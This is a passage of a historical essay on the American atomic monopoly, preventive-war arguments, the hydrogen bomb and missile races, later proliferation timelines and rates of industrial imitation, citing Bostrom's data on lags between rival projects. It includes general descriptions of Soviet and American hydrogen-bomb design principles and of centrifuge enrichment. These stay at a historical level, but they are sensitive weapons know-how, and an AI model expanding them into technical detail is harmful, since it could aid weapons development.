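In 1948 the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked a committee of Army, Navy and Air Force officers, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon, to judge what an atomic offensive would do to the Soviet Union. The war plan of the time, TROJAN, called for dropping 133 bombs on 70 target areas in about 30 days. Harmon, Rice and colleagues concluded in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort Resulting from the Strategic Air Offensive* (1949) that the attacks would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, though not permanently. They estimated that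 the attacks would kill up to 2.7 million of the 28 million people living in the target cities and harm another 4 million.

The officers did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender. They thought the bombing would confirm Soviet propaganda for most of the population and make people more willing to fight. They expected that Soviet armies could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, but would then weaken, mainly because the bombing would wreck the oil refineries and leave aircraft and vehicles short of fuel.

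These conclusions assumed that every bomb would reach its target, because the Joint Chiefs had left the chances of delivery to a separate study. The real effect could therefore have been much smaller. But Harmon and colleagues judged only the opening attacks, before any follow-up. They called the bomb the only means of quickly inflicting shock and serious damage on the Soviet ability to make war, and urged the government to prepare to deliver as many bombs as possible. The Joint Chiefs broadly agreed, although they considered the psychological forecasts informed opinion and expected the damage to the oil industry to be well above the average.

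The next war plan, Offtackle, kept the committee's assumption that the opening attacks would not defeat the Soviet Union. According to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, the Western allies expected to lose most of Western Europe, hold Britain and North Africa, keep bombing, and eventually fight their way back onto the continent as they had in 1944. The fragmentary Soviet evidence suggests that Stalin's planners expected a similar war. Neither side's planners thought in those years that the bomb could win a world war by itself.

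### The monopoly in diplomacy

American leaders first offered to give up the monopoly, on conditions. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a plan to a United Nations commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, from uranium mining onwards. It would inspect every country, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system was working.

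The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones before agreeing on controls. In December 1946 the commission voted ten to none for the American approach, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the vote had no effect without Soviet consent.

Each side proposed an order of steps that protected its own position. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own programme while the Americans still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. Weapons and Warfare calls the offer generous in the circumstances but adds that Moscow could see it as a way for the Americans to back out of their side of the bargain later. Under Gromyko's proposal, the United States would have disarmed with no way to check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb, which it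 was. Stalin had started his crash programme ten months before Baruch presented the plan, so it is doubtful that any version acceptable to Congress would have stopped him.

The bomb did not make Stalin easier to deal with either. American officials hoped he would be more willing to compromise at the foreign ministers' meeting in London in September 1945, a month after Hiroshima. Instead he took a harder line, a policy he called "tenacity and steadfastness". Holloway explains that Stalin feared seeming weak and inviting more pressure. Holloway thinks the bomb made Stalin both more cautious about war and less willing to make concessions.

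The United States made its most open diplomatic use of the bomb during the Berlin blockade. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the land routes to the western sectors of the city, and in July President Truman sent B-29s to Europe as a signal that the United States might defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons. These aircraft had not been modified to carry atomic bombs. The Western allies supplied Berlin by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. He never attacked the airlift. Fear of the bomb may have been one reason, but he had other reasons to avoid a war three years after the Second World War.

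The monopoly probably affected American commitments more than Soviet behaviour. In September 1948 Truman endorsed NSC 30, a National Security Council paper that required the armed forces to plan for using atomic weapons. In April 1949 the United States signed the North Atlantic Treaty and promised to help defend Western Europe, where Soviet ground forces were much stronger. According to Holloway, the bomb gave American leaders the confidence to make that promise.

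### The case for preventive war

Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. Their military argument came from the theory of strategic bombing, which held that no defence could stop every bomber, so the surest protection was to destroy the enemy's bombers before they took off. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, quotes one general: "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit."

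The political argument for preventive war was that Soviet leaders were irreconcilably hostile and would sooner or later have enough bombs for a surprise attack. The United States would then have to live under that threat or fight a far more destructive war, so advocates thought it better to fight while only one side had the weapon. In January 1946 Groves wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would not let any country outside a firm alliance have atomic weapons, and would destroy any such country's ability to make them. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening war to make the Soviet Union accept international control, and hoped the threat would be enough.

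The loudest public calls for preventive war came after the Soviet test. In August 1950 the Navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". The administration disowned the speech. Days later, the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to.

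The argument for preventive war depends on a later war being likely. The two countries avoided one, so an attack in 1948 would have killed millions of people to prevent a war that was not going to happen. Nobody could know that at the time, but Holloway finds little expectation in those years that a new world war would come soon. The attack also had to succeed, and the Harmon committee concluded that it would leave the Soviet government in power and its army able to invade Western Europe, which would have put America's allies at the most risk.

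Truman rejected preventive war on principle, and in a September 1950 broadcast he called it a weapon of dictators. He had told the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in July 1948 that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. The officials who reviewed strategy for him in 1950 shared the moral objection. They also expected that the Soviet Union would fight on after an American atomic attack and could still dominate most of Europe and Asia. Timing probably mattered as well. Until August 1949 the CIA told the government that the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, so officials who believed this had no reason to think that 1949 was their last chance to attack a Soviet Union without atomic weapons.

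### A larger lead after the monopoly

The Soviet test ended the monopoly but at first did little to reduce American superiority. The test used up the Soviet Union's only bomb. According to Holloway, the country had enough plutonium for a second bomb on 1 November 1949 and for a third on 28 December. Soviet bombers could reach American cities only on one-way flights, and the alternative was to smuggle bombs into harbours on merchant ships.

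CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* gives estimates for the United States and the Soviet Union. Its American figures are higher than the Department of Energy's, and its Soviet figures are much less certain.

| Year | American bombs | Soviet bombs | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 235 | 1 | 234 |
| 1950 | 369 | 5 | 364 |
| 1951 | 640 | 25 | 615 |
| 1952 | 1,005 | 50 | 955 |
| 1953 | 1,436 | 120 | 1,316 |

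The American lead in number of bombs grew more than fivefold in the four years after the monopoly ended, but the ratio of American to Soviet bombs fell from about 74 to 1 in 1950 to 12 to 1 in 1953. The distinction matters because 120 Soviet bombs could do terrible damage to the United States if Soviet aircraft could deliver them, however many bombs the Americans had.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) is about how this shifting balance influenced American policy. Many officials saw atomic superiority as an asset that would lose value as the Soviet stockpile grew. Yet Trachtenberg argues that they felt too weak to exploit it in 1950, when their forces were in poor shape. In his view, they became more willing to risk escalation by 1952 and 1953, after rearmament gave them more bombs, aircraft and overseas bases. On his account, the best time to use the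 advantage came several years after the monopoly ended.

The Korean War tested this willingness. Truman sent bombers without atomic weapons to Britain and Guam in July 1950. In April 1951, after China had entered the war, he sent bombers with atomic weapons to Guam in case the Soviet Union joined too. This was the first time since 1945 that American atomic weapons had gone abroad. Holloway says that Truman never seriously considered using them in Korea. Military studies found few good targets there, bombing China could have widened the war, and America's allies were strongly opposed.

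President Eisenhower was more open to using atomic weapons. In February 1953 he told his advisers to consider tactical atomic weapons in Korea, and his administration later hinted that it might use them. He afterwards credited the threat with the armistice of July 1953, but Russian records suggest that the main cause was Stalin's death in March. Korea is therefore weak evidence that a very large atomic lead could force an opponent to settle.

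### Whether the lead could have been decisive

A decisive lead would have let the United States defeat the Soviet Union, or force it to give up its bomb programme, with losses American leaders would accept. The simplest explanation for why this did not happen is that the bombs were too few and too weak. In 1947 the whole stockpile had the explosive energy of 260,000 tons of TNT. The Allies had dropped about 2.7 million tons of bombs on Europe during the Second World War, and they still had to invade Germany. Even this comparison overstates the stockpile's destructive power, because one large explosion wastes much of its energy on ground it has already destroyed, while many small ones spread the damage.

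This explanation works well up to 1948 but becomes weaker as the stockpile grows. The Harmon committee said that its conclusions would need revising if many more bombs reached their targets. In 1950 American intelligence analysts estimated, very tentatively, that about 200 Soviet bombs on well-chosen targets might knock the United States out of a war. The United States already had 299 bombs. Soviet industry and government might have survived such an attack better than their American counterparts, but the estimate shows that officials did not think a few hundred bombs were militarily minor.

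With a determined effort, the United States could probably have built a force of a few hundred bombs a year or two earlier, though no one has shown exactly how. It built only four bombs in 1947. If it had built bombs at the 1949 rate from the start of 1946, it would have had about 370 by the end of 1948, more than it actually had in 1950. But the Sandstone designs came too late for that, and keeping the reactors in good condition and hiring more staff at Los Alamos would have cost money that Truman was not spending on defence. The United States would also have needed more than 22 aircraft to deliver the extra bombs.

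A longer monopoly would have helped only if American production had kept growing. If the Soviet bomb had come in mid-1953, as the CIA expected, and American production had been unchanged, the United States would have had over 1,000 bombs against none. But it built most of those weapons after the Soviet test and the outbreak of the Korean War, partly in response to them, so it might have built fewer without the test. Some growth would have continued anyway, since the stockpile had already risen from 13 bombs in 1947 to 170 in 1949 before news of the test. Prolonging the monopoly would also have been difficult, because Ord judges that there is too much uranium in low-grade ore for anyone to control the supply for long.

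Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, goes further than the argument that the United States had too few bombs. He concludes from the whole arms race that the Soviet Union eventually matched every American advance, and that the United States could never sustain its superiority or take advantage of it. The events of 1950 to 1953 support his claim that it could not take advantage, because two presidents had hundreds of bombs and then more than a thousand, and neither used one. But they do not show what would have happened under a leader prepared to start a war. By 1952 or 1953 the United States might have been able to destroy the Soviet Union as an industrial power, but it probably could not have protected Western Europe at the same time. Having more bombs earlier would have removed a military obstacle to preventive war, but not Truman's other objections.

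### The response to the Soviet test

The Soviet test followed several other shocks. Herbert York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* lists the communist coup in Czechoslovakia and the Berlin blockade in 1948, and the fall of Peking to the Chinese communists early in 1949. Truman approved an expansion of atomic production in October 1949. Some officials and scientists also wanted a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off a much larger nuclear fusion explosion.

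The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb. They hoped nobody would build one and did not want the United States to be first, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb*. They thought the bomb's dangers to humanity would "wholly outweigh any military advantage". The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the president to tell the world that starting such a programme was wrong. Three of the five commissioners also opposed developing the bomb.

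Truman decided instead to develop the hydrogen bomb. When his senior advisers met with him about it, he asked whether the Russians could build one, and they said yes. He announced his decision on 31 January 1950. On the same day he ordered a review of American strategy in view of the Soviet atomic bomb and a possible Soviet hydrogen bomb.

The result was NSC-68, a paper of about 70 pages drafted at the State Department under Paul Nitze. According to Holloway, Nitze's group thought the Soviet Union would be able to launch a surprise atomic attack on the United States by 1954 or 1955. The group recommended a rapid build-up of ground, sea and air forces. Wolk (2000), in *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*, notes that it also wanted to keep American superiority in strategic atomic weapons. This was a large request, because President Truman had capped defence requests for the 1950 fiscal year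 at $14.4 billion.

Truman received NSC-68 on 7 April 1950 but did not immediately adopt it. It seemed likely to be forgotten, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*. Then North Korea invaded the South in June. The chapter *NSC-68* in *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, credits the war with persuading Truman to sign the paper, a decision that tripled the next year's defence budget. The atomic factories also expanded, and in 1952 they built 644 bombs, more than three times as many as in all the years of the monopoly.

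## Hydrogen bombs, missiles and later nuclear states, 1949 to 2006

The United States exploded its first hydrogen bomb on 1 November 1952, less than three years after President Truman decided to develop one. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb that worked on the same principle on 22 November 1955, a lag of just over three years, compared with 49 months for the atomic bomb. It had already tested a bomb that used fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, on 12 August 1953, about nine months after the American test, but that was a different and more limited kind of weapon.

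### Two Soviet hydrogen bombs

Fusion fuel, made from heavy forms of hydrogen, burns well only if it is very hot and tightly compressed. An atomic bomb supplies enough heat. The hard part is compressing a large amount of fuel before the explosion scatters it.

The physicist Andrei Sakharov proposed the first Soviet solution in 1948. His design had a core of highly enriched uranium inside alternating layers of fusion fuel and ordinary uranium, and his colleagues called it the *sloika*, or layer cake. Conventional explosives squeezed the whole ball at once. Fission in the core heated the fuel, which then released fast neutrons that split more uranium. The August 1953 test yielded 400 kilotons, about 20 times as much as the first Soviet atomic bomb. But conventional explosives can squeeze only so much material, so the designers found it very difficult to make the bomb much bigger.

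The American bomb had two separate stages inside one heavy casing. The first was an atomic bomb, which released most of its energy as X-rays. The X-rays crossed the casing ahead of the blast and crushed the second stage, which held the fusion fuel. An atomic bomb compresses fuel far more powerfully than conventional explosives, so designers could make the second stage, and the explosion, almost as large as they liked. In 1951 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested using the shock from one bomb to compress another, and the physicist Edward Teller realised that the radiation would work better.

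The device that the Americans tested in 1952 weighed 82 tons and used liquid fuel that had to be kept extremely cold, so no aircraft could have carried it. The *sloika* was a less advanced design but was closer to a usable weapon. The nine-month lag is therefore the better measure of how long the Soviet Union took to get a bomb much more powerful than the one dropped on Hiroshima. In 1955 a Soviet bomber dropped the new two-stage bomb, the first time any country had dropped one from an aircraft. Its designers had deliberately reduced its yield from 3 megatons to 1.6. The three-year lag to this test shows how long the Soviet Union took to match the American design.

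Most of the Soviet delay came before work on that design began. Sakharov and Yakov Zeldovich first considered a two-stage bomb in detail in January 1954, 14 months after the American test, and their colleagues tested one 22 months later. The Americans had taken about 20 months to get from Ulam and Teller's idea to a test. As with the atomic bomb, the Soviet Union started late and then nearly matched the American pace. Soviet physicists spent much of the 14 months working on the *sloika*, however, so that period was not purely a starting delay.

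Espionage helped the Soviet Union less with the hydrogen bomb than it had with the atomic bomb. In 1948 Klaus Fuchs passed on American ideas about the hydrogen bomb, and his reports led Soviet officials to bring in more physicists, including Sakharov. But Fuchs was arrested in early 1950, a year before Ulam and Teller found the design that worked. Some of the stolen information was also not secret for long. In March 1949 Yulii Khariton asked for two theorists to see stolen measurements of how readily heavy hydrogen fuses. Beria's officials kept the reports from them but sent them the numbers, without the source, on 27 April, 12 days after an American journal had published similar data.

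Three more countries built hydrogen bombs over the next 13 years.

| Country | First atomic bomb | First two-stage hydrogen bomb | Years between the two | Years behind the first American hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1952 | 7 | 0 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1955 | 6 | 3 |
| Britain | 1952 | 1957 | 5 | 5 |
| China | 1964 | 1967 | 3 | 15 |
| France | 1960 | 1968 | 8 | 16 |

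China tested its first atomic bomb four years after France but had a hydrogen bomb a year before France did. Both countries knew such a bomb was possible, and France was richer and had more experience of nuclear testing. French designers did not settle on a workable two-stage design until 1967, so a single missing idea may have delayed them more than any shortage of materials.

### The missile gap

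The Soviet Union led in long-range missiles at first. The R-7, the rocket that launched Sputnik, made its first successful flight in August 1957. The American Atlas missile made a successful short flight that December and flew its full range on 28 November 1958. The United States therefore lagged by four months or 15, depending on which Atlas flight is compared with the R-7's. Both countries had begun serious work by 1955, which kept the lag short.

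Many American officials expected the Soviet Union to use its lead to build a large missile force. In November 1957 a panel of advisers gave President Eisenhower the Gaither Report, which warned of what became known as the missile gap. By the summer of 1958, the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred missiles by 1960 or 1961, possibly as early as 1959. A force that large could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

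The missile gap favored the United States. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* quotes Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation. According to Ellsberg, a 1961 American intelligence estimate found four Soviet intercontinental missiles, all at one site, while the United States had about 40. His Soviet figure may be too low, because the declassified estimate of September 1961 gives 10 to 25 launchers. Even 25 was fewer than the United States had and a small fraction of what the forecasters had expected.

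Soviet leaders decided in 1958 not to build a large force of R-7 missiles. The R-7 was an excellent space rocket but a poor weapon, because it was huge, stood in the open and needed hours of preparation. Its first successful test was therefore a bad guide to when missiles would be fielded in large numbers, since the Soviet Union was ahead but chose to wait for a better missile.

In 1949 the CIA predicted the Soviet bomb four years too late because its analysts underestimated the supply of uranium. In 1958 forecasters overestimated the Soviet missile force because they assumed that a country able to build hundreds of missiles would do so. The Army and the Navy doubted the high figures, but officials sidelined their objections, according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The article also argues that the American rush to build missiles led to intercontinental missiles sooner.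 This argument is more convincing for the number of missiles than for the date of the first one, because Eisenhower had given Atlas top priority in 1955, two years before the scare over Soviet missiles.

The United States then fielded MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads and aim each at a different target, in 1970. The Soviet Union followed in 1975. A 1972 arms agreement between the two countries limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each, which left the Americans free to use their lead. But Soviet missiles were larger, and the biggest could eventually carry ten warheads, compared with three on the main American land-based missile. The Soviet Union therefore gained more from the technology on each launcher.

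### Six races between the superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom collected dates for these races in *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), his book on advanced AI, to see how large a gap between rival projects is plausible. He lists six technologies and ten countries. The five countries that built most of these technologies are below, with his estimate of the gap between the two superpowers.

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China | Gap |
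|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 1952 | 1960 | 1964 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 1957 | 1968 | 1967 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | 1971 | 1965 | 1970 | 4 months |
| Human launch | 1961 | 1961 | none | none | 2003 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 1968 | 1985 | 1971 | 4 months |
| MIRV | 1970 | 1975 | 1979 | 1985 | 2007 | 60 months |

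Bostrom's dates for the atomic bomb and the satellite are sound, but others need care. For the hydrogen bomb, he gives the year of the Soviet *sloika* test but a gap that fits only the Soviet two-stage test of 1955. He explains in a note that most of the later bomb's power came from fusion, which he takes as the mark of a true fusion bomb. The two-stage design is a better dividing line, because the American bomb of 1952 got most of its energy from splitting the uranium around the fuel and so would not qualify under his definition.

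The one-month gap in human spaceflight compares Yuri Gagarin's orbit in April 1961 with Alan Shepard's 15-minute suborbital flight in May. The first American to orbit was John Glenn, in February 1962, ten months after Gagarin. Bostrom dates missiles by when they were fielded, which gives the United States a four-month lead, but the Soviet Union was 15 months ahead in first full-range tests. Some dates for other countries are even weaker. Britain bought its 1968 missiles from the United States, and its first MIRVs entered service in 1994. China's date, 1971, is for a test flight about a decade before the missile entered service.

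Replacing the three disputed gaps with 9, 10 and 15 months lowers the average of the six from 26 months to about 25, and the median from 20 months to about 13. Both sets of figures support Bostrom's conclusion that lags of a few months to a few years are typical. However, that conclusion applies only to the nearest follower, and both superpowers were spending heavily on nearly everything in the table. Britain, France and China usually took years longer.

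Bostrom also argues that some lag will remain however closely rivals watch each other, because a project that has backed a worse approach may need many months to switch, even if it can see that another is better. The Soviet change from the *sloika* to the two-stage bomb is an example.

Over very long periods, he says, technologies have spread faster and faster. China kept the secret of silk for over 2,000 years, and Europeans learned to make porcelain only in the eighteenth century, more than a thousand years after the Chinese. But countries that set out to build an atomic bomb after 1970 usually took longer than earlier ones, even though most of the science was in print by then.

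### The slowdown after 1970

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans compared all 17 countries that had firmly decided to build a bomb. By his count, the seven projects that began before 1970 all succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began from 1970 onwards had succeeded, taking about 17 years on average. Six countries had given up, and Iran's outcome was uncertain.

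His chart gives these times for the ten that succeeded, counted from the decision to the first successful test or the first usable weapon.

| Country | Decision | Years to success |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 4 |
| Britain | 1946 | 6 |
| France | 1954 | 6 |
| China | 1955 | 9 |
| Israel | 1958 | 15 |
| India | 1964 | 10 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 |
| South Africa | 1974 | 5 |
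| North Korea | 1980 | 29 |

The later average rests on only three countries, and without North Korea it drops to less than 12 years. North Korea's time would be three years shorter if Hymans counted its 2006 test, which he considers a failure. The start dates are uncertain, and he warns that every list of past nuclear programmes is unreliable. The fall in the success rate is harder to dismiss than the rise in the average time, because it does not depend on exactly when each programme began.

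Experts had expected the opposite. Hymans quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1976 that within 10 or 15 years even fairly unindustrialised countries would not find it difficult to make bombs. Most of the later countries had also run a research reactor for years before they decided to build a bomb, so they already had some nuclear experience.

### Britain and the value of experience

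Britain is a useful test of how much time prior experience saves. A British team had worked at Los Alamos during the war, and one of its members, William Penney, later led the design of the British bomb. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut off nearly all cooperation, so the British had to rely mainly on what they already knew. They tested a plutonium bomb on 3 October 1952, more than seven years after the first American test and three years after the Soviet one.

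Hymans counts six years from decision to bomb for both Britain, which had sent a team to Los Alamos, and France, which had not. The comparison is unfair to Britain in one respect, because France started eight years later and could draw on more published research. Even so, it gives no sign that working on the first bomb saved a country several years.

The wait for plutonium explains much of this. Britain's first production reactor started in October 1950, and the designers did not receive plutonium until 1952. The Americans had kept British scientists out of the plutonium works at Hanford, so Britain had much less experience in producing plutonium than in designing the weapon. That design experience probably saved Penney and his colleagues time, but they could not test a weapon until the plutonium was ready.

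### Designing a bomb from published sources

Livermore's Nth Country Experiment, named after the unknown next country to get the bomb, tested how hard it was for people with no experience designing nuclear weapons to design one. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began work in 1964. They had to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield and could use the laboratory's computers. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn later left.

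The physicists could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that a raised eyebrow could not give them an accidental hint (National Security Archive, 2025). They could have designed a simple gun-type uranium bomb much sooner, but chose a plutonium implosion bomb because it offered more power and was a more interesting problem. Two reviewers later remarked that a real government might have cared more about quick results.

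The laboratory expected the experiment to take a year. It took three person-years over about two and a half years, and ended with a hypothetical test in April 1967. Dobson later recalled being told that the explosion would have been about the size of the one at Hiroshima. The bomb was too large for a missile but would have fitted in an aircraft or a truck.

The experiment left out making the plutonium, which would have been the main expense. A colleague estimated that the reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run, and would need a staff of several hundred. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, because these three were in the top quarter of new American PhDs. The physicists said they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without a test.

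MacKenzie and Spinardi base their case for tacit knowledge on the history of the bomb's spread and on designers' recollections of their work. Designers have to judge whether a calculation is good enough and whether a small flaw matters, and they learn this largely from senior colleagues who review their work. Explosives and electronics experts need similar practical skill to produce a shock wave of exactly the right shape. If most of this knowledge exists only in people, each new country has to rediscover part of it, however much has been published, which would help explain why later programmes were not faster.

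The Livermore experiment is evidence against the strongest version of this argument, because beginners produced a credible design without help from experienced designers. But they did it on paper, so the experiment doesn't show how much trouble they would have had working with the explosives and the metal. Britain's six years also fit the argument poorly, since its scientists had more first-hand experience than those of any other follower, yet it was no quicker than France. Tacit knowledge may matter most in the reactors and enrichment plants, where few of the British had worked.

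### Pakistan's stolen centrifuges

Pakistan stole knowledge about uranium enrichment, the part of bomb-making that scientists at Los Alamos could teach least about. In the 1970s the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium for power stations. He obtained designs for its centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the slightly lighter uranium-235 can be drawn off. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975. A bomb programme needs thousands of these centrifuges connected in series and running smoothly for months.

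Even with the centrifuge designs, Pakistan needed many years to build a weapon. Its engineers had to buy special steel and precision parts abroad, often through front companies, and learn to keep the centrifuges from breaking. Hymans counts 18 years from Pakistan's decision in 1972 to its first usable weapon in about 1990, and about 14 of those years came after Khan's return. Other analysts date the weapon several years earlier. Pakistan first tested one in 1998.

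In 2004 Khan confessed to selling restricted nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, so these countries started with much of the same technology as Pakistan. Libya bought centrifuges and even drawings of a bomb, but had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003. Iran learned to enrich uranium on a large scale. The technology Khan stole had helped Pakistan build a bomb, and these different results suggest that a country's engineers and industry mattered as much as the designs.

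### Treaties, pressure and weaker states

Later programmes also faced opposition that earlier ones had not. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, credit the treaty and the system around it with limiting nuclear weapons to nine countries. They argue that inspectors and intelligence agencies succeeded because fissile material is hard to get and the plants that make it are hard to hide.

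A government that has to hide its work will probably be slower even if nobody catches it, because it must buy equipment in small lots through intermediaries and may have to avoid the largest and most efficient plants. Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), replies that inspections were weak until the early 1990s. Inspectors and Western intelligence agencies did not discover Iraq's large programme until the end of the Gulf War in 1991, but the slowdown had begun well before then.

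This is a good answer on inspections, but it leaves out pressure and force. The United States pressed South Korea to abandon its programme in the 1970s. Libya gave up its programme after years of sanctions, Iraq lost most of its plants after a war, and Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007. Outside opposition therefore played some part in at least four of the six abandoned programmes. The United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025, so Iran's record does not reflect difficulty alone either.

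The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably also changed which countries tried to build a bomb. West Germany and Japan had the industry and scientists to build one fairly quickly, but joined the treaty and went without. If the most capable countries drop out, the average development time will rise even when the bomb is no harder to build.

Lack of money does not explain much of the difference. Iraq spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s and produced no highly enriched uranium. According to Hymans, the countries that failed were, on average, richer per person at the start than those that succeeded. He blames weak institutions. He argues that rulers who can easily overrule officials interfere in technical decisions and reward loyalty over competence, and that scientists then lose the freedom and motivation to do good work. Saddam Hussein's scientists began with enthusiasm after Israel bombed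 an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but lost it after years of distrust and bullying.

China seems to contradict this, since Mao's government was poor, isolated and given to political campaigns, yet it built a bomb in nine years. Soviet advisers helped until 1960. Hymans gives much of the credit to General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and protected his experts from politics. Hymans thinks that if China had not finished the bomb before the Cultural Revolution began in 1966, it would probably have had to wait until the upheaval ended a decade later. But China tested its hydrogen bomb in June 1967, a year into the Cultural Revolution, so a determined government could evidently protect at least one weapons project.

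South Africa is the best evidence that the bomb had not become harder to build. It decided to build one in 1974 and, by Hymans's count, had it five years later, faster than Britain or France. Five years understates the work involved, because South Africa had started building an enrichment plant before the decision. It also had its own uranium, was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the time, and chose a gun-type uranium bomb, the simple design that Dobson and Pipkorn had passed over.

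## How fast companies and countries copy civilian technology

By 2006 only about ten countries had built nuclear weapons, and the superpowers had run only a few other close races, which is too few cases to give a reliable average lag. Companies copy each other's products often, so economists have timed copying in much larger samples. Their results range from a few months to several decades, mainly because they measured different things.

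### The cost and time of imitation

In 1981 the economists Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first study to measure the cost of imitation, which Mansfield later summarised in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. They chose 48 new products, more or less at random, from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States, and compared the innovator's costs and time for each product with an imitator's. They measured time from the start of a firm's applied research to the day it put the product on sale, and counted spending on factories and marketing as well as research.

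On average, the imitator spent 65 percent as much as the innovator and took 70 percent as long. But for about half the products, the imitator took either less than 40 percent of the innovator's time or longer than the innovator. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, although the copy was no better than the original. In many of these cases, the innovator had more experience with related products, and this know-how was not in its patents.

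The sample included 14 products that nobody had yet imitated, so it is less biased towards quick copying than a list of famous races. For those 14, however, the figures are the innovators' own estimates of what a rival would need. The executives who advised General Groves in 1945 made the same kind of estimate and overestimated how long the Soviet Union would take.

A much larger survey gave similar times. For *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987), Levin, Klevorick and colleagues asked 650 research executives in 130 lines of business how long a firm would need to duplicate a rival's innovation well enough to significantly affect the market. For a major patented product, the typical answer was one to three years in 64 of 129 industries and three to five years in another 40. For an ordinary product without a patent, the most common answer was six months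 to a year.

In 42 of 127 industries, the executives typically expected that duplicating a major patented product would cost more than the innovator's own research, or that nobody could do it in time. *Innovation Versus Imitation* (1991), a study of Swiss firms, also found that products that cost more to copy tended to take longer to copy.

### How soon rivals find out

In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), Mansfield used data from 100 American firms to measure how quickly rivals learned about new technology. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new one worked within about a year. Competitors will therefore often know about a multi-year project long before anything is on sale.

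Levin and colleagues asked the executives they surveyed how firms learn about a rival's new products. On a scale from 1 to 7, the executives rated independent research highest, at 5.0, followed by taking the product apart at 4.8 and buying a licence at 4.6. Hiring the innovator's researchers scored 4.1. A firm's own research helps it learn about a rival's products because engineers who are already working on a problem can make more of what they hear. David Holloway gave the same explanation for why Soviet physicists could use stolen reports.

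Engineers also learn from each other directly. In *The Sources of Innovation*, von Hippel (1988) points out that much of the know-how they need is too specialised to have been published. They can work it out themselves, which is slow, or ask other specialists, who often work for competitors.

*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, a later study, used citations to scientific papers to trace the spread of ideas and found longer lags between firms, typically 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. This is consistent with Mansfield, because a citation appears only after the second firm has used an idea and written about it.

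### A worked example

Suppose a leader takes five years from the start of its research to put a product on sale. At Mansfield's average ratio, a follower needs 0.70 × 5 = 3.5 years to develop its own version. The lag also depends on when the follower starts.

| Follower starts | Ratio of imitation time to innovation time | Starting delay | Development time | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months after the leader starts | 0.70 | −3.5 years | 3.5 years | none |
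| 18 months after the leader starts | 1.00 | −3.5 years | 5 years | 1.5 years |
| When the product goes on sale | 0.40 | 0 | 2 years | 2 years |
| When the product goes on sale | 0.70 | 0 | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |
| When the product goes on sale | 1.00 | 0 | 5 years | 5 years |
| One year after the product goes on sale | 0.70 | 1 year | 3.5 years | 4.5 years |

The first row is probably too favourable to the follower. A firm that starts before the leader has finished has no product to take apart and must solve many of the same problems, so a ratio of 1.00 is more realistic. Both early rows also assume that the leader decided to develop the product on the first day of its research.

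### When competitors enter a market

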